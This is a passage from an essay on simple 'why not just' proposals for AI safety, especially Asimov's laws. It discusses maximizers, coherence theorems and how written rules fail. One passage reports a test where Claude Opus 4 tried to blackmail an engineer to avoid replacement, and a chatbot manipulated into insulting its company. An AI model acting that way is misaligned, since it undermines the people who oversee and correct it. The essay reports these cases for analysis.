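# "Why not just" proposals for safe AI: the rebuttals that never assumed a maximizing agent

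## What "why not just" proposals are, and what it means to assume a maximizer

In AI safety, a "why not just" proposal is a simple way to keep AI from doing serious harm that would make the harder work unnecessary if it succeeded. It usually comes from a newcomer, phrased as a question. Four of these proposals are far more common than the rest: writing rules into the machine, raising it as parents raise a child, having it learn from many examples of good behaviour, and letting it work more or less as it likes but checking its answers before anybody acts on them.

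The best-known set of rules is the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in 1942. A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it. Asimov told an interviewer in 1986 that he expected those sixty-odd words to outlast everything else he had written, according to Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026), and so far he looks right. In September 2026 the investor Tyler Winklevoss wrote that AI companies "can hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today" and asked what they were waiting for. Novak (2026), in *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse*, replied that there are countless ways to define "harm", and that draining every bank account in the country would physically injure nobody,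 at least not at first.

The child-rearing proposal goes back to Alan Turing, who suggested building a "child machine" and educating it rather than trying to build an adult mind outright. Manila Bulletin's *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) uses his idea to criticize today's chatbots, which developers train on vast amounts of text and turn out as finished "adults". The columnist points out that children learn by trying things, making mistakes and having someone guide them.

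Much of the appeal of training on good examples is that AI companies already do something close to it. Checking the answers is how people already deal with experts whose skills they can't match. For example, a client who could not design a bridge can still hire an inspector.

### The FAQ tradition

Organized replies to these proposals go back at least to 2004. On 15 July of that year, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened, a non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) launched a website about the faults of Asimov's laws. In the press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), the institute's director called the film's constraints "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI. Two days later, somebody on a physics forum posted *Are Asimov's three laws of robotics safe?*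 (2004), which described the laws as "a common suggestion" and referred readers to the new site.

The suggestion stayed common. In 2011 a contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, asked *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* The question was a request for the standard rebuttal, not a proposal. The contributor had skimmed the most likely articles without finding it. In 2018 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers much the same question in *Could Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics Ensure Safe AI?* One reader answered that the point of the laws was to illustrate the holes in them, and another proposed putting that answer into an FAQ and never raising the subject again.

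Proper FAQs now exist. *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, an invitation to beginners on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AISafety.info, an interactive FAQ from a team around Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with an accompanying website of further answers. One of those answers, *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, deals with upbringing and imitation together.

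Not all of these answers assume that the AI is a maximizer. The first reply in the 2011 thread did, starting from an AI "built as a utility-maximizer", which would treat any rule that held it back as an obstacle to get round. AISafety.info's *Why can’t we just use Asimov’s Three Laws of Robotics?* argues without that assumption that "harm" seems a simple word only because people bring so much context to it, and that any list of rules will almost certainly miss situations its writers did not foresee. Both replies conclude that rules will not work, but a reader who doubts that future machines will be utility maximizers has reason, so far, to reject only the 2011 reply.

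### What a maximizer is

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total. Suppose a machine has to get a parcel to a customer by noon. It scores delivery on time at 10, delivery an hour late at 6, and a lost parcel at 0. It has three ways to send the parcel:

| Option | On time (10) | Late (6) | Lost (0) | Expected utility |
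|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Motorbike | 90% | 0% | 10% | 9 + 0 = 9 |
| Motorbike, ignoring red lights | 95% | 0% | 5% | 9.5 + 0 = 9.5 |

The maximizer sends the motorbike through the red lights, even though this scores only half a point more than careful riding. It would do the same for a thousandth of a point. It ignores pedestrians because nobody included them in the score. A large enough penalty for running someone over would change its choice, but then the designer has to remember pedestrians and anything else that might be in the way between the depot and the customer.

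That is roughly why maximizers feature so prominently in writing about AI risk. A small mistake in the numbers can lead to a large mistake in behavior, because the agent pursues the highest total wherever it lies. The definition does not restrict what the numbers measure, though, so a machine that scored the late delivery at 10 and the punctual one at 0 would be just as much a maximizer.

### Must a capable machine be one?

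The coherence argument is the best-known reason for thinking so. An agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. If it starts with a cup of tea, it will pay a penny to swap the tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It then has the same tea and three fewer pennies. Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument generalizes from such cases: an agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer is open to losses by its own standards, a highly capable agent would not accept such losses, and so a highly capable agent will act like an expected-utility maximizer. People who use the argument often add that such an agent will probably gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal.

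Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion has next to no content, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches. We can define a utility function over whole histories, with U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the robot in fact takes after the history h, and 0 otherwise. The robot scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it is a perfect maximizer. We therefore can't predict what a machine will do from the fact that it maximizes *some* utility function, and we certainly can't conclude that it will pursue goals out in the world. Shah did not infer that AI is safe. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but that is a prediction about what people will build, and it needs its own argument.

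The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI risk had often cited as proof that an agent must act like an expected-utility maximizer or else be liable to choose options that are worse by its own standards. He found that none of them states this. The most famous, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, establishes that an agent's preferences match expected-utility maximization exactly when they meet four conditions. It contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Another, the complete class theorem, does concern strategies that do worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

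Thornley argues against completeness, the assumption that an agent's preferences have no gaps. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but they probably don't. This is a gap in their preferences, and an agent with such gaps can't be an expected-utility maximizer. A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg minus a little money. The agent can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it knows what trades are coming and can think ahead, this policy keeps it safe without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

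Shah replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" very narrowly, and that it is easy to prove a theorem against circular preferences like the tea-drinker's. He also thought he had already made much the same criticism in different words. The two hardly differ on the main point, which is that getting from "capable" to "maximizer" takes premises that the theorems do not supply.

One can accept all of this and still think that the coherence argument has some force. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, when the question is what is likely. A machine is not coherent on the inside just because somebody can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes,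 and then accepts a dollar off for coming only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it could have had for $5. The program may have wanted that exact sequence of purchases, but if it has something like preferences, for gym access and for money, and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it has a reason to change. Its makers, who are paying for the waste, also have a reason to change it, and less wasteful competitors will have an advantage over it.

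Grace guesses that a machine reformed in this way would be much the same as before, but with less internal conflict. It would want the gym and the money in a steady ratio, and would be very unlikely to start caring only about performing the right twitch at the right moment. Because it would waste less effort, it would pursue its aims more effectively, so pressure towards coherence is, on average, also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. She cautions that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it have evidently not been enough to make humans coherent. Nor is it obvious that the argument applies to a system with nothing like preferences.

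This seems about right. A machine could still be a maximizer, but one has to argue for that case by case, from how people build and select the machine. A rebuttal that starts from a maximizer is then only as strong as that argument.

### Taking the maximizer out

We can test whether a rebuttal needs a maximizer by replacing the maximizer with a simpler machine and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Three substitutes cover most cases.

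One is a rule-following clerk, which applies its rulebook as it understands the words and takes no interest in what comes of it. Another is an imitator, which does whatever the people in its examples would most probably have done, as far as it can tell. The last is an agent content with "good enough". It has a goal, but it takes the first option that clears some threshold and looks no further. With a threshold of 7 in the parcel example, it might consider the van, see an 8, and send the van. (It might also happen to consider the red-light run first, and take that. It has no urge to find the extreme option, but it has nothing against it either.)

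The two replies about Asimov's laws fare differently if the machine is a clerk instead of a maximizer. The claim that the machine will treat its rules as obstacles fails, because the clerk wants nothing that the rules could obstruct. The claim that "harm" is vague and that lists miss cases still holds, because a clerk also has to decide what counts as harm, and its rulebook covers no more cases than a maximizer's. An objection is maximizer-independent if its conclusion still follows when nobody assumes that the machine maximizes anything.

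The rebuttal to raising an AI like a child doesn't assume a maximizer either. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?* points out that an AI may not have it in its nature to pick up values as a child does, just as a cat doesn't have it in its nature to learn to speak English. The cat's inability doesn't come from maximizing expected utility, and the AI's need not either.

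The Journal's *The big AI worry may not be that it betrays us* points out that the trouble in Asimov's plots nearly always comes from robots following the laws exactly rather than breaking them, which fits the clerk well. But one of the article's modern examples is a hospital scheduling system which, told to minimize waiting times, may learn that complicated patients are inconvenient. Minimizing is maximizing with the sign reversed, so this example assumes a maximizer. It is easy to replace the system with a clerk who follows the rule "see the shortest cases first". On a busy day the complicated patients will wait just as long, though nobody in the building is optimizing anything.

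An objection that fails the test may still be correct about maximizers, and somebody may build one. An objection that passes shows that the proposal still fails without a maximizer, but not how bad the failure would be. These two questions are easy to confuse when the example is a powerful maximizer with the wrong numbers, because the rules fail when it looks for a way past them, and the failure is grave because it is good at looking. With the clerk in its place, the rules still fail, but the result might be a wrongly refused permit that a supervisor puts right the same afternoon, or something much worse, depending on what the clerk is in charge of and whether anyone can correct it. AISafety.info concludes only that raising a child AI is "harder than it sounds", which a person could accept without expecting a catastrophe.

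## Written rules such as Asimov's laws: the case for them and where they fail

Many machines that could easily kill people already run under strict rules. A lift does not move while its doors are open, and a railway signal stays red while a train is on the stretch of track beyond it. A lift doesn't need the right values to be safe, because engineers worked out what it must never do, made it physically unable to do it, and tested it. Legal systems also depend on written rules to govern people.

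Asimov saw his laws as safety features like those of everyday objects. In a passage quoted on an Aberystwyth University page, he points out that knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and asks readers to think of a robot as one more artifact. He was tired of stories in which the robot destroys its maker, and he thought competent engineers would build in something to prevent that.

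Anyone can read a written rule before the machine goes into service, and object to it. People who work next to the machine know what it will not do. An inspector can stage the forbidden situation and see what happens. A passenger in a hurry can't talk an automatic lift into leaving with its doors open, though he might well persuade a human operator. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, argues that a machine could follow a consistent set of principles far more rigorously than most people, who abandon theirs when emotions run high. Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computing professionals, points out that Asimov's laws also have the advantage of protecting everyone equally, without favoring the robot's owner, whereas organizations usually design their computer systems for their own benefit.

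### The text of the laws

Asimov worked out the laws in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and first printed them in the story "Runaround" in 1942. They come in order of priority:

1. A robot may not injure a human being. Nor may it let a human being come to harm through inaction.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with either of the laws above.

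In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which takes priority over his earlier laws. It repeats the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being".

Asimov spent the years in between finding ways for the laws to go wrong. He wrote gratefully that there was "just enough ambiguity in the Three Laws" to keep supplying him with new plots. A story is poor evidence of how often a rule will fail, because its writer picks the unlucky case, but it can show how a rule might fail. That matters because anyone who offers the laws as a substitute for harder work on AI safety needs them to hold up in unlucky cases too.

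### Four stories, four failures

The trouble in "Liar!" (1941) comes from the vague word "harm" in the First Law. A factory accidentally makes a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. Herbie knows what each person hopes to hear and that disappointment hurts. Since the First Law forbids it to hurt people, it tells them what they would like to be true. It tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she loves also loves her, when he is about to marry somebody else. Whether Herbie has kept the law depends on whether "harm" includes hurt feelings and, if it does, on how a small hurt today compares with a worse one next week, but the law doesn't settle either question.

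The term "human being" is no safer. Clarke notes that a manufacturer could define it by height, skin colour or accent, and the robot would then faithfully protect only the people who fit. One of Asimov's own characters worries that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be". Even an ordinary adverb can be ambiguous. In another story, somebody orders a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly", and the robot, which is much stronger than a person, bends the bar and ruins the mechanism.

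In "Runaround" everyone understands the words, but two rules conflict. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place that turns out to be dangerous for it. The order has little force because they gave it casually, and its makers gave Speedy an unusually strong drive to protect itself. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* describes how the danger weakens whenever the robot backs away and the order then sends it towards the selenium again, so it ends up going round in circles.

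We can write this as an inequality. Let *d* be Speedy's distance from the danger in metres. Suppose that the order pulls it forward with a constant strength *O*, and that self-protection pushes it back with a strength of *S/d*, which grows as it gets closer. Speedy advances whenever

*O > S/d*, or equivalently *d > S/O*,

and retreats whenever *d* is smaller than *S/O*. Take *O* = 2 and *S* = 600, both invented. The dividing line is then at 600/2 = 300 metres. At 400 metres the push is only 1.5, so Speedy goes forward. At 200 metres it is 3, so Speedy turns back. It is free to move sideways, though, and so it circles the danger at 300 metres. If the selenium lies 50 metres from the danger, Speedy will never reach it, because the order would need a strength of more than 600/50 = 12.

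The engineers solve the problem by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law. If a threat to a human raises the pull from 2 to 102, Speedy keeps advancing as long as 102 > 600/*d*, which takes it to within 6 metres.

The laws as printed would have avoided the standstill. If obedience always outranks self-protection, Speedy gets the selenium or is lost trying. A robot that weighs its rules against each other will therefore sometimes circle as Speedy did, while one that ranks them strictly will obey a casual order even if that destroys it. Strict ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts within a single law, as when two people are in equal danger and the robot can reach only one. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, list this problem separately from conflicts between rules, noting that a machine whose only rule is never to harm humans is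 stuck if everything it could do, including nothing, harms somebody. At the end of "Liar!", Calvin points out to Herbie that it will hurt two of her colleagues whether or not it answers their question, and Herbie breaks down. Asimov's later robots choose at random in such cases, which lets them act, but either choice breaks the law.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) shows how the exact wording of a rule can matter. People at a research station sometimes have to work near gamma rays, for periods short enough to be fairly harmless, but the robots keep "rescuing" them. The management therefore obtains some robots whose First Law forbids injuring a human being but omits the clause about inaction. Calvin sees that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight before it did any harm. Once the weight was falling, however,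 nothing would oblige the robot to catch it.

No word in the shortened law is especially vague here, and no two laws conflict. There is simply a gap, a case that the rule does not cover. The full version has gaps as well. In *The Naked Sun*, somebody has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot serve it. Neither robot knows that it is helping to poison anyone. A character complains that the manufacturers have left words out of the First Law, which really forbids a robot only to do what will injure a human *to its knowledge*. (The plot of "Little Lost Robot" itself starts from somebody's choice of words. An angry engineer tells one of the altered robots to go and lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical ones.)

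A rule can also apply more broadly than its writers intended. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), giant computers called the Machines run the world economy and begin to make small errors. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have interpreted the First Law as covering humanity as a whole, and because humanity would suffer without them, they are arranging for some of their opponents to lose their positions. Clarke adds that the errors also keep people believing that the Machines are fallible and still need humans. Nobody ordered this or would have agreed to it. Yet the First Law forbids allowing harm through inaction, so it requires the Machines to act if harm to humanity counts as harm to humans and losing the Machines would harm humanity.

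The Zeroth Law states this reading explicitly. In *Robots and Empire*, a robot formulates the law, and a human roboticist immediately objects that one can point to an injured person but not to an injured humanity. Jack Williamson had already taken a protective rule to its limit in "With Folded Hands" (1947), where robots are directed to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. *Robot Ethics* (2007), an editorial in *Science*, recounts that they end up forbidding people to do almost anything, in case somebody gets hurt.

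### The same failures at a park gate

Written rules had all of these problems long before robots existed. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's toy car. General words have clear cases and borderline cases where nobody has decided whether they apply, a feature Hart later called "open texture". He thought that more careful drafting could not eliminate the borderline cases, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances.

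Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied with the case of a working military truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the council meant to keep it out, so even an apparently clear case may depend on the rule's purpose.

Suppose the rule-following clerk now guards the gate. A woman arrives on a mobility scooter. He has to let her in or turn her away, and "no vehicles" doesn't settle which. Then an ambulance pulls up. Another rule requires him to admit the emergency services at once, but the rulebook doesn't specify which rule takes priority. Later a man carries in a go-kart in pieces, assembles it behind the bandstand and drives off across the grass. The rule only forbids vehicles to *enter*, and the go-kart wasn't yet a vehicle when he carried it in.

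The clerk can extend a rule too far just as easily. If the rule is to let no visitor come to harm, he will fence off the pond, stop children climbing the trees, and close the park when it gets windy. Each time, he asks whether somebody could get hurt, and the answer is yes. He goes too far because the rule sets no limit on precautions, even though he isn't trying to minimize injuries.

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Suppose a lifeguard has orders to let nobody drown, and two swimmers get into trouble at opposite ends of the bay. He can't save both, so he breaks the order whichever swimmer he goes to, and also if he does nothing.

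All four failures therefore pass the substitution test, though extension is weaker without a maximizer. A maximizer would search for risks and find ingenious ways to remove them, while the clerk deals only with those he happens to notice. An agent content with "good enough" would stop at some tolerable level of risk, but the First Law doesn't specify one, so somebody would have to add it.

Written rules work reasonably well in courts and lifts because both have a fallback. When it's unclear whether a rule covers a case, a judge decides, another judge may hear an appeal, and the legislature can rewrite the rule afterwards. A lift can simply stop. A switch detects whether the door is open, and engineers can arrange for the lift to stay where it is if the switch fails, which annoys passengers but is rarely dangerous. Asimov's robots can't rely on stopping, because the First Law also forbids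 harm through inaction. A robot that is unsure what to do may therefore break the First Law by standing still.

### How much of the First Law can one program?

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), an attempt to turn Asimov's First Law into code, gives examples of machines that follow instructions with harmful or dangerous results. In the first, a user tells a software agent to bring disk usage below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot repairs a pothole but leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, along with chunks of tar and an oil slick.

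They did not try to define harm. Instead they let people list conditions that the agent must not upset, using a constraint called *dont-disturb*. Let *W*₀ be a description of the world before the agent starts, *W*ⱼ a description after its *j*-th action, and *C* the condition. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(*C*) if, for every step *j* and every particular thing that *C* might be about,

if *C* is true in *W*₀, then *C* is true in *W*ⱼ.

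In the disk example, *C* is "*f* is on the backup tape, or *f* is still a file", where *f* can be any file. Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex. Before adding this step to its plan, it checks whether deleting the file could make *C* false, and finds that it could, because the file is not on the tape. The agent can then back up the file first or look for another way to free space. If there is no safe way, it refuses the order. The check is generally fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects an action has multiplied by the size of the constraints.

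Weld and Etzioni designed their agent to accept any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints, not to maximize, because finding the best plan might mean examining all of them. This working design for a "good enough" agent still needed safeguards to keep it from deleting people's documents.

Unlike Asimov's laws, Weld and Etzioni's constraints can never contradict one another, because they only require the agent to avoid making things worse. If a private file is already open for everyone to read when the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to close it. An agent that does nothing therefore breaks no constraint, however many there are. The lift has the same advantage, and Weld and Etzioni achieved it by formalizing only the half of the First Law that forbids causing injury.

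They did consider the other half of the law, under which an agent would prevent harm by others. They thought such an agent might tidy up while its user was still working, and that users would find its vigilance extremely annoying. In a complex world where it lacked full information, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent. They called any attempt to formalize this part of the law "fraught with difficulties".

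Even the half that they formalized rests on the strong assumptions that the agent starts with complete and correct information about the world, that only its own actions change anything, and that every action has exactly the effects it expects. These assumptions are reasonable for a file system that nothing else is modifying, but not for a kitchen where a toddler is playing. Someone also has to think of each condition and write it down. The constraint about backups, for example, doesn't stop an agent from e-mailing a user's diary to her employer.

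### What roboticists and philosophers made of the laws

About a decade later Lee McCauley, a researcher in Memphis, e-mailed a handful of people in AI and robotics to ask whether anyone could implement the laws in future robots. The University of Memphis's *The 3 Laws of Robotics* prints five of the replies, and McCauley (2007) later discussed them in *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics*. He wrote to people he had met or whose papers he knew, so the replies are useful for the reasons they give, not as a poll of the field.

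James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University asked how one would encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham also named vagueness as the main obstacle, and gave the example of a parent who forcibly restrains a child about to do something dangerous. The same act by a stranger might count as harm. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California reported that robotics textbooks did not even mention the laws. She wrote that the software that keeps real robots safe was complex and distributed, and did not break down easily into a hierarchy of rules. She added that the aims behind the laws were still a priority for any robot that deals with people.

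David Bourne, also at Carnegie Mellon, raised a problem that would remain even if every word of the rules were clear. To obey a rule against injuring people, a robot has to know what its actions will lead to, and he wrote that this is unknowable in the absolute. The robot can look before it moves its arm, but it may fail to see a person standing there, and looking is itself an action that may have consequences. The World Economic Forum (2016) gives a similar example. A ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in the yard, or it may land in a busy street and make a driver swerve and crash. A robot could understand the rule "don't cause a crash" and still not know where the ball will land.

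Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College replied that most robots couldn't even recognize a person as a person, and that this was the easiest of the concepts they would need. That part of his answer is out of date, since ordinary cameras now detect people routinely. He added that a robot able to grasp the other concepts, such as "harm" and "intentions", probably wouldn't run on simple rules, and would follow spoken ones about as well as people do. Language models now take rules in plain English, so how well a machine follows such rules has become a practical question.

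Sloman also objected that the laws are unethical. He saw no reason why a robot with as much intelligence and as many friends as we have should live under different ethical laws from ours. Anderson's critique develops this objection, starting from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot named Andrew to take himself apart. The Second Law obliges him to obey, and he can't fight them off without risking a breach of the First. Andrew seems to enjoy his work, to be aware of himself and to want his freedom. Anderson argues that a robot like this meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for having rights, and that it is therefore wrong to impose the laws on him.

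She then argues that the laws are unsatisfactory even if real robots will have no rights. She borrows from Immanuel Kant, who thought that we owe animals nothing directly but should not be cruel to them, because people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. By the same reasoning, laws that let people abuse a humanlike machine are likely to make people treat one another worse. In the story, the bullies turn on the man who comes to rescue Andrew.

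Anderson's argument doesn't depend on maximizing, so it easily passes the substitution test. But it addresses a different question from that of Kuffner and Bourne, who doubt that the laws would reliably protect people. Her argument would apply even if they did. She isn't against giving machines principles, but she prefers a list of duties that people can amend as new cases turn up, where each duty can give way to a stronger one. She admits that such a list has no procedure for deciding between conflicting duties, and hopes that a machine could learn one from experts' judgments about particular cases.

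### Would better rules do, or more of them?

Asimov wrote his three laws for stories, and professionals with a few years and a large budget would no doubt write better ones. If the ambulance is stuck at the gate, the council can add an exception for ambulances, which solves that problem for good. If people keep smuggling in go-karts, it can change the rule's "enter" to "enter or be in". Many safety codes grew this way, with a new paragraph after each accident.

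But each added rule contains words that also need interpreting. An exception for "emergency vehicles" covers the ambulance, but the clerk must still decide about a doctor in her own car or a vet on his way to an injured animal. Adding rules also creates more possible conflicts, because a set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three laws make 3 pairs. Clarke tried to write out all the laws that Asimov's robots would need, adding, among others, a duty to do the job the robot was built for and a ban on helping to make robots that aren't subject to the laws. He ended up with seven laws, which make 21 pairs. A handbook of a hundred rules has 4,950. Most of these pairs will never conflict, but somebody has to find the ones that will. Ranking all the rules in advance determines which one takes precedence, but it may be the wrong one to follow in a particular case.

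Designers can also make the rules more precise. Instead of forbidding harm, they might forbid the robot to press on a person with more than, say, 100 newtons of force. An inspector can test that in an afternoon, but a robot that obeys the rule perfectly can still hand a toddler a bottle of bleach. The vaguer rule against harm covered that case, so the designers will now need another rule for bleach, and then one for medicines. Weld and Etzioni also gave up coverage for precision when they replaced "harm" with a list.

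Adding rules also weakens the advantages that made rules attractive. People can read three laws and object to them, but hardly anyone will read five thousand. An inspector can test each rule separately, but not every combination of them. Clarke thought that the laws' simplicity would gradually disappear under "complexity, legalisms, and semantic richness", and that any political process for writing real ones would probably produce generalities too fuzzy for any engineer to program. He concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain what robots do. That seems about right for a robot with general duties among people, but it is too strong if it includes lifts, where the rule covers one well-understood danger and stopping is safe.

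None of this counts against using a long rulebook as one safeguard among several, though a machine that treated its rules as obstacles would raise further problems. Rulebooks work best where their failures are small enough to survive and somebody revises the rules afterwards. Revision is harder once the rules are built into machines. Clarke points out that the rules' effects may be scattered across the whole system, with no single part to replace, and that there will always be old models around. Asimov considered this problem, and the manufacturer in his stories only leases its robots so that it can withdraw every model after twenty-five years at most.

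## Does a machine that understands language escape the objections to rules?

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) that roboticists in 2009 explained why they didn't build Asimov's laws into robots by saying that the laws "are in English" and asking how anyone was supposed to program that. Today anyone can paste the laws into the instructions of a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, and the model will explain them and apply them to new cases. Given a rule against vehicles in the park, it can usually tell that nobody meant to keep out an ambulance.

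The older worry was about machines that couldn't understand language. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until events match its user's specification. The user wants to save his mother from a burning building. As a precaution, the device has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump makes any future in which he presses it extremely unlikely. A burning beam then kills him before he can reach the button. This future fits the specification because he never pressed it. The pump understands nothing about mothers or regret, so it can't detect that anything has gone wrong.

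A language model would notice, but the main question is how much that helps. Rules may have failed only because machines didn't understand them, or some of the failures might remain even if machines understood the rules perfectly.

### Too clever to be so stupid

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines start designing ever smarter machines, and the paradox is that people fear such machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". His example is an order to make all people happy. The machine could kill everyone so that no unhappy people remain. It could also lobotomize people, surgically fix smiles on their faces, or give them a daily cocktail of cocaine, Ecstasy and other drugs. Any human who heard the order would know that it meant none of these.

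Yampolskiy did not think the paradox removed the danger. He mentioned the view that a superintelligent machine must, by definition, have at least an average person's common sense, but listed it among the ways of denying that there is a problem. He thought explicit rules were easy to implement but unlikely to serve their purpose.

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) takes the paradox as proof that the frightening scenarios make no sense. The nanny is an AI that sets out to maximize human happiness and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, had made a similar point in 2006 about Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny smileys. He argued that such an AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

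Loosemore starts from the fact that any capable machine will know its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its information goes out of date, and it has to stop searching before it has considered everything. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that the drip is plainly such a mistake. The scenario only works if the nanny replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", because the machine has to treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are sometimes wrong. He thinks no intelligent machine could tolerate this contradiction, and that it would redesign itself to take more context into account.

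He was criticizing a particular design, a logic-based system with explicit goals that maximizes expected utility. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints together determine what happens, as he thought they do in human brains. He noted that there were about seven billion working examples of his preferred design, all of them human brains, and none of the design he criticized. Language models are much closer to the design he preferred, and they have much of the common sense he expected, so he has turned out to be largely right on that point.

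### Knowing what somebody meant

But Loosemore's argument doesn't establish that correcting a machine's beliefs will change what it does. When the programmers tell the nanny that the drip is a mistake, they correct its beliefs about what they wanted. That is enough if its goal was to do what they wanted. But if its goal was simply the state that the drip produces, it hasn't made a mistake, and it can agree with everything they say and still start the drip.

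People often understand what a rule is for and still act against its purpose. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislature meant to tax, and that knowledge helps him find a scheme the law doesn't cover. The park clerk can do the same without maximizing anything. During a work-to-rule dispute, he turns the ambulance away because the rules allow it, even though he knows the council would be horrified. The objection that understanding differs from caring therefore doesn't depend on the agent being a maximizer.

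One version of the objection does assume a maximizer. Yudkowsky considered adding a "do what I mean" instruction, but argued that programmers could get that wrong too. For example, a machine told to maximize their satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. If checking is a step the machine must take, and not another quantity to maximize, the machine would just check, so Loosemore seems to have the stronger argument.

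All this shows only that a machine can understand an instruction without obeying it. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, and the models usually do. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes some exceptions. Users got the delivery company DPD's customer-service chatbot to swear at them and to write a poem calling DPD useless, though it could presumably have worked out that DPD wouldn't like this. In a test by Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4 learned from a company's e-mails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. The company was fictional, and the researchers had asked the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, so the test provides little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Newport compares the usual method of training on human feedback to Asimov's laws, because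 both produce good behaviour most of the time but strange behaviour in unusual cases.

### How well models judge by written rules

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested whether a model can apply rules the way people would want. The researchers had a language model recall decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, most of them science fiction, and list other things the machine could have done. For six of the works, including "Runaround" and *The Terminator*, three people marked each option as desirable or undesirable. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, then judged the same options with or without a set of rules. In a second round, the researchers told it to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to follow any rules it had been given.

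| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what's best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws after one automatic amendment | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

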